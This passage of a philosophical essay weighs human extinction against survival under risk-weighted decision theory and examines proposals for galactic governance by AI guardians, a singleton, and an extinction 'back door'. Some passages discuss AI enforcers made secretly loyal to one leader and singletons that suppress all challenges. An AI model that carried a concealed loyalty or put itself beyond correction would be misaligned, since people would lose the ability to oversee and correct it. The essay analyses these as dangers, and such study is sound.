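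In Pettigrew's model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion, by slightly reducing the chance that humanity has any long future at all. If the foundation's work had a side effect that raised the probability of a miserable future by the same amount, it would cancel this reduction. Developing a weapon that could kill everyone would surely carry a greater than one-in-a-trillion risk of leaving someone in a position to rule the survivors.

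### Doom Twice or Once

The same caution can have odd results when extinction could happen now or later. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example "Doom Twice or Once", humanity knows of one other planet where civilisation may arise. Both planets face the familiar gamble between a utopia worth 100 (70%) and a dystopia worth −100 (30%), and both will turn out the same way. With r(x) = x², the gamble is worth −2 on each planet, so humanity has decided to end its own civilisation. It can do so now, or wait to see whether it develops the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. This technology has a 50% chance of being feasible.

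If humanity acts now, the gamble on the other planet goes ahead, with a value of −2. Waiting halves the chance that it goes ahead, so we might expect the result to be better than −2. But the calculation for waiting is as follows:

- The chance of a dystopia on the other planet is 15%, with a weight of 1 − 0.85² = 27.75%.
- The chance of a utopia there is 35%, with a weight of 0.35² = 12.25%.
- Otherwise both planets are empty, with a value of 0.

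The value of waiting is therefore −27.75 + 12.25 = −15.5. Compared with acting now, waiting cuts the weight of the dystopia by a little less than half, from 51% to 27.75%, but cuts the weight of the utopia by three quarters, from 49% to 12.25%. So a cautious humanity should give up the chance to prevent a gamble that it considers unacceptable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is enough reason to reject risk-weighted expected utility.

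The example assumes that all civilisations have the same fate. If their fates were independent, caution would be much less of an obstacle. Stefánsson describes a treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or raise it by 2. A cautious doctor might refuse to give it to one patient but should be willing to give it to a hundred, because the chance that their total wellbeing would fall is only 0.04%.

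The same applies to planets. A cautious person would reject the gamble on one planet, but under r(x) = x², a hundred such planets with independent histories have a total value of about +3,500. A galaxy of independent settlements is therefore a much safer gamble than one where a single regime or AI design determines everyone's fate.

### If goodness has a limit and badness does not

*Beyond Existential Risk* contains an argument against survival that needs no special attitude to risk. It starts from a capped view of value, on which further happy lives add less and less value and the total value of a future never passes a fixed limit. In "Common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives in a peaceful society, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Few of us would give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of something even better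 and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that Common-sense utopia already has a large part of the value of the best possible future.

It is much harder to believe that badness has a limit. In "Common-sense Infernotopia", someone has used all the resources of the solar system to support huge numbers of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose that this future is coming and that we have two options:

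1. Let it happen.
2. Create a technology that has a probability p of ending civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins, but otherwise makes the hell ten times as large.

If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the first option has a value of −1 and the second −10 × (1 − p), so the technology is worth creating only if p is above 0.9. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the condition as p below 0.1, but the quantity that must be below 0.1 is 1 − p, the chance of the larger hell. If badness had a limit and the first hell were already close to it, a hell ten times as large might be only 1% worse. We should then accept a 99% chance of the larger hell for about a 1% chance of escape, which seems reckless with so many lives.

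If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, even a tiny chance of the worst future can outweigh everything else. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, and a hell around a single star is worth −1. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so a hell that filled them all would be worth −10^22. Survival can add at most 1 in value, so its expected value is negative if the chance of the worst future is above 1 in 10^22. Pettigrew's probability for the miserable future he considers is 1 in 10 million, which is 10^15 times that threshold.

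*Beyond Existential Risk* makes this argument to discredit capped value, not to recommend extinction. Someone might defend maxipok, the rule of avoiding existential catastrophe above all, by saying that almost any surviving civilisation would come close to the limit of goodness, leaving little else worth improving. The paper replies that on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

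Someone who wanted to keep the limit on goodness could add a limit on badness, but would then have to accept the reckless choice about Infernotopia. The universe may also already contain vast numbers of beings elsewhere, in which case anything humanity did would change the total only slightly. Even with a limit, value rises almost in a straight line over small changes, so someone who accepted the limit would act much like someone who rejected it. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that they would still care much more about losses than gains. Without a limit on either side, a universe full of happiness could balance a universe full of suffering, and we would again have to ask which is more likely, unless we held the lexical threshold view.

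### Letting tiny probabilities decide

In both arguments against survival, outcomes that will almost certainly never happen determine the conclusion. Many people find this absurd, whatever the conclusion is. They often make the same complaint about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a leading concern. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for longtermism gives the example of spending $1 billion on a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now.

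Ignoring small probabilities isn't a simple solution. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, we should give up a certain good, however large, for a tiny enough chance of something enormously better. On a timid theory, we may pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

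A series of small steps can lead from reasonable choices to reckless ones. A 99.9% chance of a hell around ten stars seems worse than a certain hell around one star. A 99.8% chance of a hell around a hundred stars seems worse still. After about 50,000 such steps, the probability would be roughly 1 in 5 × 10^21, and we would have to say that this chance of an unimaginably large hell was worse than a certain hell around one star.

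The real universe is too small for that many steps. With 10^22 stars within reach, we can make the hell ten times larger only 22 times, and its probability would then still be about 98%. Someone could accept all 22 steps and still ignore a probability of 1 in 10^22. They would have to explain what they would do in a larger universe, but they could judge whether humanity should survive in this one without relying on the capped-value argument.

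*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people managed without formal decision theory for almost all of history, and that they can set it aside without being irrational if it leads to paradox when values are huge. But if we set it aside whenever values are huge, we also lose the calculation that made survival look so valuable.

Ignoring small probabilities would reverse Pettigrew's result as well. If a cautious donor ignored every future less likely than 1 in a million, the miserable future would drop out and the happy one would remain. If the cut-off were 1 in 10,000, both would drop out, and the donor would compare a middling future worth 10^11 with extinction at 10^4. Survival is better in both cases. However, any cut-off faces Huemer's problem that risks can be small individually but not together. A thousand different tyrannies, each with a probability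 of 1 in 10 million, have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000.

The objection about tiny probabilities also does not apply to someone who thinks a terrible future is fairly likely. Suppose its probability is 0.3%, as in the illustrative calculation for a galaxy that fills permanently with suffering, and that any other future is either as good as that one is bad or worth about nothing. Under expected utility, survival is better than extinction if the good future has a probability above 0.3%. This threshold rises to about 3% with Pettigrew's exponent of 1.5, and to about 8% with r(x) = x².

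## Making prevention a requirement of long-term governance

Few people who fear a tormented galaxy want humanity to die out in order to avoid one. Most would rather make such a future less likely, and Stone wants to do this with a governance system that reaches every settlement. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, he lists six requirements for it:

1. It spreads through the reachable universe ahead of human civilisation, or at least alongside it.
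2. Nobody can overthrow it, manipulate it, sidestep it or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-ending disaster or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations and become part of them or work with them.

Stone says that anything with this much knowledge and power is basically God, and that humanity may have to build a superintelligence before it settles other stars. One reader objected that a superintelligence will almost certainly control the physical world long before there is an interstellar civilisation anyway. Stone replied that the first mission might leave before then, and that its settlers might later resist being governed by an AI.

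### Two reasons for including suffering

Most of this list would be the same if Stone cared only about galaxy-ending disasters. He includes astronomical suffering because he thinks it would be the worst outcome and because somebody might destroy the galaxy to end it, two reasons that support somewhat different rules.

Whether anyone wants to destroy the galaxy depends on what people believe about suffering, which may have little to do with how much of it there is. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher describes Torres's scenario in which some settlers become extreme negative utilitarians and try to eliminate suffering by eliminating everyone who can suffer. Preventing astronomical suffering would not satisfy them, because they would object to ordinary suffering too. And if fear of such people were the only reason to require prevention, hiding a hell would work as well as ending it, because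 a hell that nobody knew about would give nobody a motive.

This reason would also matter less if the system worked as Stone intends, since a system that could stop every attempt to destroy the galaxy would do so however many people tried. Removing the motive is useful mainly in case the system fails to stop an attempt. If the system stops 99% of attempts and 100 groups try over a billion years, one succeeds on average. If preventing suffering removes nine tenths of the attempts, the average falls to 0.1. Stone's example of an attacker with this motive is an AI built purely to end astronomical suffering. It might not care about its own survival, in which case threats would not deter it.

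Making the rule too important could even encourage such attempts. Danaher suspects that people who take remote but terrible possibilities very seriously are the most likely to strike first. If a government taught every settlement that almost anything is justified to prevent a hell, it might produce some of the people Stone fears.

If we want to prevent extreme suffering because of how bad it is, it matters just as much when it is hidden as when it is widely known. But how bad the suffering is doesn't suffice to justify a rule either.

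### From the worst outcome to a rule

Even if locked-in astronomical suffering is the worst possible outcome, preventing it should be a core requirement of long-term governance only if the outcome has a real chance of happening, the rule would make it less likely overall, and the rule's benefits would justify the sacrifices it requires. People sensibly protect themselves against tooth decay rather than meteorites because tooth decay is far more likely, even though being killed by a meteorite is much worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. It argues that they may still deserve priority because so few people work on them, and because avoiding one terrible condition may be easier than meeting all the conditions for a utopia.

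Suppose that without a rule there is a 1% chance of a hellish future and a 99% chance of a good one worth 100. The rule cuts the chance of hell to 0.1%, but the restrictions it requires lower the value of a good future by 5%. If hell has a value of −h, the expected values are as follows:

- Without the rule: 0.99 × 100 − 0.01h = 99 − 0.01h
- With the rule: 0.999 × 95 − 0.001h = 94.905 − 0.001h

| Value of the hellish future | Without the rule | With the rule |
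|---|---|---|
| −100 | 98.0 | 94.8 |
| −455 | 94.45 | 94.45 |
| −1,000 | 89.0 | 93.9 |

The rule is worth having only if hell is more than about 4.5 times as bad as the good future is good. This threshold depends heavily on the rule's cost. If the rule lowered the value of a good future by only 1%, it would be worth having for any hell worse than −11. If the rule cut the chance of hell from 0.3% to 0.03%, a 5% cost would be acceptable only if hell were at least about 17.5 times as bad as the good future is good.

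#### What maxipok leaves out

Bostrom's maxipok is a rule of thumb to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. It would favour the rule against hell however bad hell was, because that rule raises the chance from 99% to 99.9%. It would more strongly favour a policy that removed a 1% risk of extinction for the same 5% loss of value, since that policy raises the chance to 100%. But if a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and this hell −1,000, the policy against extinction lowers expected value by 4, while the rule against hell raises it by 4.9.

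A formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* makes it easier to see what goes wrong. Let P be the probability of avoiding the catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if we do avoid it, measured upwards from the catastrophe. The subscript b stands for doing nothing special and x for the policy. The policy changes expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the rest is the effect on futures that avoid it. For the rule against hell, K_b is 100 + h, so the change is 0.009 × (100 + h) − 0.999 × 5. The benefit grows as hell gets worse, while the loss stays at about 5. Maxipok includes the 0.009 but not h or the loss.

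Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, works best if almost every possible future is either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt this, including the possibility that groups with different values will divide up space. In a galaxy divided this way, a policy might reduce the number of hellish star systems from 10,000 to 100, though the galaxy as a whole would be well worth having either way. Under Maxipok, this reduction would count for nothing because the policy would not have prevented an existential catastrophe.

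#### A constraint, a priority or a weight

The strictest form of the rule would never allow any risk of astronomical suffering. Every settlement carries some risk, so nobody could found one. A more practical rule would forbid the enforcer from causing astronomical suffering itself. The enforcer could always obey this rule, but the rule wouldn't require it to stop anyone else.

The rule could instead give prevention priority over every other aim. The enforcer would choose whichever policy had the lowest chance of hell, and consider happiness or freedom only to break ties. But two policies will hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so happiness and freedom would rarely affect the choice. The enforcer would have to sacrifice half the happiness in the galaxy even if that only lowered the chance of hell from 0.1% to 0.0999%.

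Torres recommends a different kind of priority, maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin ignores probability. In the worked example, the worst case is the same hell with or without the rule, so maximin gives no reason to give anything up to make that hell ten times less likely. It does give a reason to stay on Earth, where no hell could be as large, and Torres uses it to argue against settling space.

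Giving suffering a heavy weight avoids these results. If bad things count four to ten times as much as good things, as MacAskill estimates, and the hell and the good future are about the same size, the rule in the example is not quite worth having at four times and clearly worth having at ten. But an enforcer that weighs suffering against other things will sometimes leave people in a hell because rescuing them would mean giving up too much.

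Governments already combine firm rules with weighing costs and benefits. A state can consider costs when it decides how many prison inspectors to hire, and still forbid torture without selling exemptions. A galactic government could likewise ban creating hells outright and set a limited budget for finding them. Most people who call prevention a "requirement" could probably accept this arrangement, although it would not guarantee that every hell was prevented.

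Settlers with different religions and cultures could also agree on the prohibition more easily than on a shared idea of utopia, without having to accept Stone's ranking. Kovic (2021) argues from a weakly negative utilitarian view that we are obliged to make settling space as safe as possible. Tomasik favours a compromise in which people who care mainly about suffering let others settle space in exchange for stronger safeguards. Both sides would have reason to look for safeguards that sacrifice little, since almost anyone could accept a rule that meant a 1% loss.

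### What the proposed designs could detect and stop

Stone first imagined the governance system as a group of AI guardians, but disliked what this implied for freedom and listed requirements instead. A reader of his essay described such guardians in more detail. A superintelligence would make countless identical copies of itself and send one with every settlement mission. Each copy would act alone in its own star system, so a settlement four light years away would not have to wait eight years for an answer from home. The copies would still cooperate loosely against threats such as an invasion of self-replicating machines. To keep them loyal for trillions of years, their designer would make their values almost impossible to alter, even in response to new evidence.

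A local guardian could probably notice cruelty early and stop it quickly. But it could do nothing about settlers who had left without one, and it might overlook kinds of suffering its designers had not thought of. Every copy would have the same blind spot, so none could correct the others.

Stone has since considered ways to avoid needing guardians everywhere. One is to cap the energy and matter any settlement may own just below the amount needed to cause a galaxy-ending disaster, which might be one star's worth or a million. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else would break up settlements that exceeded the cap. Violations should be fairly easy to detect, since it's hard to hide the use of a million stars. But settlements might pool their resources, so the enforcer would have to monitor their communications and draw borders between them.

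Such a limit would work much better against disasters than against suffering. If making the vacuum collapse took the energy of a hundred stars, the limit would prevent it, but one star provides more than enough energy for a hell. Wildlife reserves around a single star could produce more suffering within months than there has been in all of Earth's history. If each settlement could keep only one Earth's worth of animals, reaching that total would take up to a billion years, but people would have to leave almost all of their star's energy unused. A limit of one star per settlement would still be useful because it would prevent a single ruler from creating a galaxy-wide hell, but it would not prevent a hundred million smaller hells, each confined to its own star.

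Stone also suggests building monitors into the machinery that every settlement uses, an idea he takes from Jacob Watts. The monitors would instantly delete irrelevant data and alert others to danger instead of acting themselves. They would be less threatening than an armed guardian, and may be enough to catch somebody building an enormous physics experiment, since the alarm could go off long before the machine was ready. But a suffering digital mind might look like any other computation, so detecting it could require examining every program in the settlement. The alarm might also do little good. If the nearest neighbours were four light years away, it would take four years to reach them, and ships travelling at 10% of the speed of light would need another 40 years to arrive. The settlement might then be too well defended to enter.

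Humanity could also expand without creating any independent settlements. Machines would gather energy and materials from other stars, while people stayed at home or lived in virtual worlds with no way of affecting anything outside. People in virtual worlds couldn't make the vacuum collapse, but they might still create and torture digital minds, so these worlds would need governing too. The machines might also suffer, and a civilisation confined to one corner of the universe would be poorly placed to respond to hostile aliens.

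Stone's most extreme idea is to move civilisations apart so fast that the expansion of the universe eventually separates them forever. This would protect each from the others' mistakes but use an enormous amount of energy. It would be a terrible way to deal with suffering, because nobody could ever rescue the inhabitants of a civilisation that became a hell.

#### Waiting

The simplest plan is to delay settlement until after what Stone and others call a long reflection, a period in which humanity thinks carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. Enforcing a delay is much easier than policing a galaxy, because it requires controlling launches from only one solar system, where messages take hours at most.

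Danaher describes a disagreement about delay between Bostrom and Torres. Bostrom has argued that every second of delay wastes an astronomical number of possible lives, while Torres would like the delay to last as long as possible. A temporary delay loses much less value than a permanent restriction. If a good future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, waiting a thousand years loses a millionth of that value. If the good future is worth 100 and a hell is worth −100, the wait is worthwhile if it shifts more than a one-in-two-million chance from hell to the good future.

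It is harder to say whether waiting to settle space would help. Waiting would do little good if cruel, indifferent or fanatical people ended up making the decision, and any aliens who did not wait could settle the stars first. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a better reason for delay: settlers who spread out before reaching any agreement would find it very hard to coordinate afterwards.

### Measures for the next few decades

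MacAskill makes more immediate proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). One is to make important commitments explicitly temporary, with a clause that ends a new law or institution unless people reauthorise it. The clause could take effect after 20 years, for example, or after a certain amount of computation, which would make sense if AI was changing society much faster than usual. He quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

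Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and those came into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He especially recommends temporary commitments on issues where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space.

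He also suggests delaying claims to those resources. A country or company that took control of the Sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. A treaty could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, or allow it only for science. Restrictions could also apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, which might make them easier to accept now. MacAskill thinks governments aren't taking such proposals seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. He also expects many of the essay's ideas to turn out to be misguided. Kovic is pessimistic because space governance has made almost no progress in recent decades.

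Temporary commitments are a good way to begin but would be a poor way to govern a galaxy permanently. If a ban on creating hells came up for renewal every 20 years, it would face 50 million votes in a billion years. Even if each vote had only a one-in-a-million chance of going the wrong way, about 50 would. Distant settlements also couldn't vote together. Under Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws, a settlement could receive a proposal and return its answer in time only if it was within 9.5 light years.

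### When the guardian is the danger

An enforcer that nobody can overthrow would be extremely dangerous if it had the wrong values. It would be an example of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. Today, a badly governed country may lose out to competitors or be invaded, and its people may emigrate or copy ideas from more successful places. A civilisation under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, because there would be nobody outside it.

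A galactic government that met Stone's requirements would be a singleton. It would have most of what a cruel regime needs to make itself permanent, including machines that could enforce its constitution indefinitely. Stone admits that his proposal sounds very authoritarian, and he has since added that a solution should not itself make s-risks more likely.

The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which removes the danger from terrorists at a permanent cost of 5%, never gets any worse than that. Suppose the terrorists had a 10% chance of killing everyone, so that the government seemed a good idea, at 95 against 90. If there was also a probability c that the government would turn into a hell worth −100, its expected value would be

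95 × (1 − c) − 100 × c = 95 − 195c

This is below 90 if c is more than about 2.6%. So a government that removed a 10% risk of extinction but created a 3% risk of hell would do more harm than good.

The same problem affects the rule that cuts the chance of hell from 1% to 0.1%. If enforcing it adds a 0.5% chance that the enforcer creates a hell, the rule is worth having only if hell is more than about 11 times as bad as the good future is good. If enforcement adds 0.9% or more, the rule can't be worth having however bad hell is, because it no longer makes hell less likely. This is the most serious gap in the argument from "worst outcome" to "core requirement", because the worse hell would be, the more we should also fear an enforcer that might create one.

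Somebody could take control of the enforcer before it left Earth. MacAskill discusses an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could help people seize power. The enforcer's makers could train it to be loyal to one leader, or give it a loyalty that nobody else could detect. Its copies would then carry that loyalty to every star they reached. Forethought also considers a less sinister possibility, in which the organisation that builds the first superintelligence gradually turns into something like a world government because its board has the final say whenever the AI's instructions are unclear.

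In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković objects that if diversity is dangerous enough to justify a Leviathan in space, it would justify one on Earth as well. People on Earth will probably also become far more diverse as technology lets them change their bodies and minds, and they will live much closer together than settlers will. Ćirković also thinks no one has shown that suppressing diversity would cause less suffering than it prevented. This is a good objection to Torres, who expects differences between settlers to cause wars. It is less damaging to a rule against hells, because a government can forbid torture without making everyone alike. But preventing torture everywhere might require so much surveillance that people would have little freedom left to be different.

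#### Limiting the guardian

Bostrom thinks humanity's descendants will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it need not be oppressive. If so, the important question is what kind they form. He also argues that a singleton could stop wasteful races to claim resources in space and change the conditions of competition so that evolution did not lead to a terrible outcome. For example, if settlements that used suffering workers grew faster than their neighbours, independent settlements might be unable to stop the practice from spreading, but a singleton could ban it everywhere.

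Such a singleton might have a very narrow mandate. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Even with so narrow a mandate, the singleton might have to watch every computer to enforce a ban on digital torture. The limits on its actions would also have to last as long as it did, and someone who captured it would presumably try to remove them.

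Dividing power between several guardians would make capture harder. Suppose each settlement has five guardians, and at least three must agree before anyone can use force. If each has a 1% chance of being corrupt and the chances are independent, the chance that three or more are corrupt is only about 1 in 100,000. If all five are identical copies of one original, the chance is still 1%, because they are all corrupt if the original is. So dividing power works only if different people design the guardians in different ways, which conflicts with the plan to send identical ones everywhere. Different guardians might also disagree about what counts as a hell and fail to stop one.

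Independent civilisations could instead enforce the rule on one another. Bostrom describes a moral code that tells its followers to treat other followers better than outsiders. If enough people followed it and could check on each other, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. A code against torture would be harder to enforce between stars, because a settlement that could feed and defend itself would lose little if outsiders refused to deal with it. Stone also doubts that agreements among billions of civilisations would hold, since a few could ignore them and pool their resources.

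Finally, people could keep the power to revise the guardian's rules. This would let them correct a mistake about what suffering is, but it would also let tyrants and fanatics weaken the rules. One compromise would be to make it easier to protect a new kind of mind than to remove protection from an old one. Protecting too much would still do harm, especially if later generations couldn't undo it. Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it. People could then see from their neighbours that things could be better, but this would help only if they could still change the guardian.

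### Who decides what counts as suffering

The guardian needs a definition of what to prevent, and the definitions that writers on s-risks use would lead to very different laws. If it had to stop any settlement from causing more suffering than Earth's whole history, it would close most large nature reserves. If it had to stop only suffering that was significant relative to all expected future suffering, it would need forecasts for the entire galaxy, and extreme suffering on a small scale might become legal because conditions had got worse elsewhere.

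The Center on Long-Term Risk describes s-risks as intense *involuntary* suffering. "Involuntary" sensibly excludes the pain of people who choose to run marathons, but it could also exclude the pain of workers whose makers designed them to accept constant pain. A guardian couldn't protect these workers by asking for their consent, because they would give it. But a guardian that ignored consent altogether might stop people from taking painful risks for good reasons.

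Deciding which minds to protect would be even harder, since experts disagree about whether computers can suffer. Suppose a settlement wants to create a trillion digital workers. Each would produce benefits worth 1, but if such workers can suffer, each would also suffer harm worth 20. A guardian that weighed harms and benefits would forbid them if it thought there was more than a 5% chance that they could suffer. One that enforced an absolute constraint would forbid them if there was any chance at all, and might therefore have to ban most computing. A guardian that was sure computers feel nothing would permit any number of them, and if it was wrong, it would stop anyone who tried to end their suffering.

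The founders of the system would have to make these decisions on behalf of beings who mostly don't exist yet. Animals will never be able to vote, and people might deny digital minds a vote because they doubt that those minds feel anything. This is a good reason to follow MacAskill's advice and keep early decisions about AI rights temporary. Aliens would raise the same difficulty. Stone wants the system to join or work with any new civilisation it finds, but the guardian would first have to learn which alien behaviours were signs of pain.

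## Keeping extinction available as a last resort

Stone's back door is meant for use if the guardian fails to prevent astronomical suffering. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, he writes that setting off a galaxy-ending disaster "may be morally preferable" in some situations, but he does not say who would decide or on what evidence.

### The case for a way out

Suppose a regime has filled the galaxy with miserable lives, the suffering will last a billion years, and only painless extinction could stop it. If this future is worth −100 and an empty galaxy is worth 0, extinction would make the worst outcome 100 units better. Accepting this requires only the belief that a future of almost nothing but suffering is worse than an empty one.

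Traditional utilitarians might want the option as well as negative utilitarians. Knutsson points out that traditional utilitarianism also makes it right to kill everyone painlessly if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness and no other act would have better results. This would be so even if the people alive at the time were happy, as long as the misery of those who came after them would outweigh all the happiness.

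The option might also do some good even if nobody uses it. Stone fears that somebody will destroy the galaxy to end suffering, and an official procedure with high standards of evidence could give such a person less reason to act alone. A ruler who wanted to live might treat his subjects better if he knew the option existed.

However, the back door conflicts with Stone's requirement that nobody can overthrow or sidestep the governance system. If the system controls the back door, a regime that captures the system can lock the door. If someone outside the system controls it, they can override the system. A cruel regime would also try to find and disable the back door as soon as it took power, so whoever controlled the door would be under pressure to act early, when the evidence was weakest.

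### False alarms

A false alarm would end a civilisation that was going to have a good future. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a hellish future worth −100 and a 99% chance of a good one worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the option always works when it should. Preventing the hellish future adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to expected value. If a false alarm ends a good future with probability f, the option also subtracts 0.99 × f × 100 = 99f, so it does more harm than good once f is above about 1%. If the hellish future is ten times as bad, the benefit is 10 and the limit is about 10%.

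The limit falls if hell is less likely to begin with:

| Chance of a hellish future | Limit on false alarms if hell is as bad as the good future is good | Limit if hell is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, so the lower rows may be more realistic.

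Stone's argument that small risks add up to near certainty also applies to his own back door. A 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole of history. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so the chance would have to be about one in a billion per century. A false alarm near the end would destroy less, but this only about doubles the limit. If each of a hundred million settlements had its own detector, and any one of them could end the whole galaxy, each detector's chance of a false alarm would have to be about one in 10^17 per century.

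Requiring several detectors to agree would help a great deal if their errors were independent. Suppose each of three detectors gives a false alarm in 1% of good futures and misses 10% of hells. All three would give a false alarm in one good future in a million, and all three would still detect 73% of hells. But if their designers shared a mistaken theory of which minds can suffer, all three could be wrong together.

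#### Mistakes about which minds suffer

A galaxy's people might have good lives worth 100 in total and rely on enormous numbers of computers. The computers' pain has a value of −1,100 if they can suffer and 0 if they can't. If the probability that they can suffer is q, the galaxy's expected value is 100 − 1,100q, which is negative once q is above about 9%. A guardian that chose extinction whenever the expected value fell below zero, the value of an empty galaxy, would kill everyone if q were 10%, despite a 90% chance that the computers couldn't suffer and it was killing happy people for nothing.

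The guardian could instead require near certainty before acting. But there is no agreed test for suffering in a computer, so the guardian might never act on behalf of digital minds, who could be the most numerous victims.

### Theft and threats

The limit on false alarms has to cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. As with the guardians, dividing control among several people would make misuse harder. But if five people all had to agree, a regime could disable the option by capturing one of them. Requiring three of the five to agree is a reasonable compromise, although the holders would need trustworthy successors for as long as civilisation lasted.

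Someone who controlled the option of extinction could also do harm by threatening to use it, since people who wanted to live might give in to almost any demand. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) discusses the philosopher John Leslie's list of "risks from philosophy", which are ideas that could make extinction more likely. The list includes carrying out threats of revenge. Knutsson thinks ideas that favour revenge and carrying out threats plausibly make astronomical suffering more likely too. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the option will deter cruel rulers, because it can deter them only if they believe somebody is willing to carry out the threat.

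People who don't control the option could also exploit it. A group that did not fear death could threaten to create enough suffering to trigger it. A cautious tyrant could learn how much suffering would trigger it and stay just below that level. Keeping the rules secret would make both tactics harder, but it would also weaken the deterrent and prevent people from consenting to the arrangement.

### People whose lives are good

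Even a terrible galaxy would probably contain some people who wanted to go on living. *Not all extinctions are equal* proposes judging the process of extinction partly by whether people suffered and consented. A painless extinction could still fail the test of consent.

Before leaving Earth, the founders could all agree to keep extinction available as a last resort, much as a patient can tell doctors in advance when to stop treatment. But their descendants would have had no say in that agreement, and a patient's instructions apply only to the patient's own life.

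Knutsson's example of a drive to hospital helps distinguish having the option of extinction from using it. It is acceptable to drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but not just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Someone could defend keeping extinction available as a similar small risk that everyone bears to prevent extreme suffering. Using that option while happy people are still alive is more like deliberately running over the pedestrians.

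A defender of keeping the extinction option could reply that the regime's victims never consented either. Knutsson thinks it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering when the benefit goes to others and does not reduce anything bad. On this view, it is hard to justify settling the galaxy simply to create more happy people. That seems a better reason to be cautious before settlement than to kill the settlers afterwards.

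In a mixed galaxy, ending the whole civilisation is also a poor way to end the suffering. In the earlier example of 999 settlements worth +1 each and one hellish settlement worth −1,000, ending the whole civilisation raises the total from −1 to 0. Ending only the hellish settlement raises it to 999, and freeing its inhabitants would be better still. On the total view, ending the whole civilisation makes sense only if nobody can stop the suffering separately. Someone who holds a lexical threshold view would also prefer to stop the suffering separately, as long as no extreme suffering remained elsewhere.

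### Williams's warning

Williams's remark about annihilating the planet was a warning against judging suffering as an ideal observer would. This observer, an idea popular with utilitarians, knows about all suffering, cares about it impartially, and wants as little of it as possible. The idea is meant to correct our bias towards people close to us. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams asks what it would be like to feel everything every creature is suffering, even for a few seconds. He answers that it would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and that if we acted on it we would destroy Earth and any other planet with similar suffering.

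He concludes that we should not decide what to do from this standpoint. He sees our concern for strangers and animals as an extension of ordinary human sympathy, and our inability to care equally about all suffering as "a condition of our existence and our sanity". The warning applies to Stone's guardian, because if it paid attention only to suffering, it might use the back door in an ordinary galaxy, much like the ruler in Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism.

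Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports that Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu both reply that an observer who also considered happiness would not want to destroy the planet. Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect otherwise. Grau answers that an observer at all like us would be in such torment that also sharing the world's pleasures would be little consolation. He compares this with Dostoevsky's character Alyosha, who refuses to create a happy world if it requires torturing one small child to death. Grau accepts, however, that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one.

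Singer and Savulescu seem right that a guardian should count happiness. Grau's reply gives more reason to doubt the judgement of anyone in such torment than to think they would be right to destroy the world. An AI guardian might count suffering without feeling it, but it would still need reliable figures. Knutsson quotes two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The economist F. Bailey Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a score of 3, while the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them −8. Since experts can disagree this much about chickens, a guardian could easily be wrong about minds that nobody has met yet.

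### When survivors can still choose

If we are unsure whether the future will be good, we should keep civilisation going until we know more, because survivors who regret surviving can choose extinction later, whereas extinction is irreversible. This is the argument from option value, and it counts heavily against choosing extinction on uncertain evidence.

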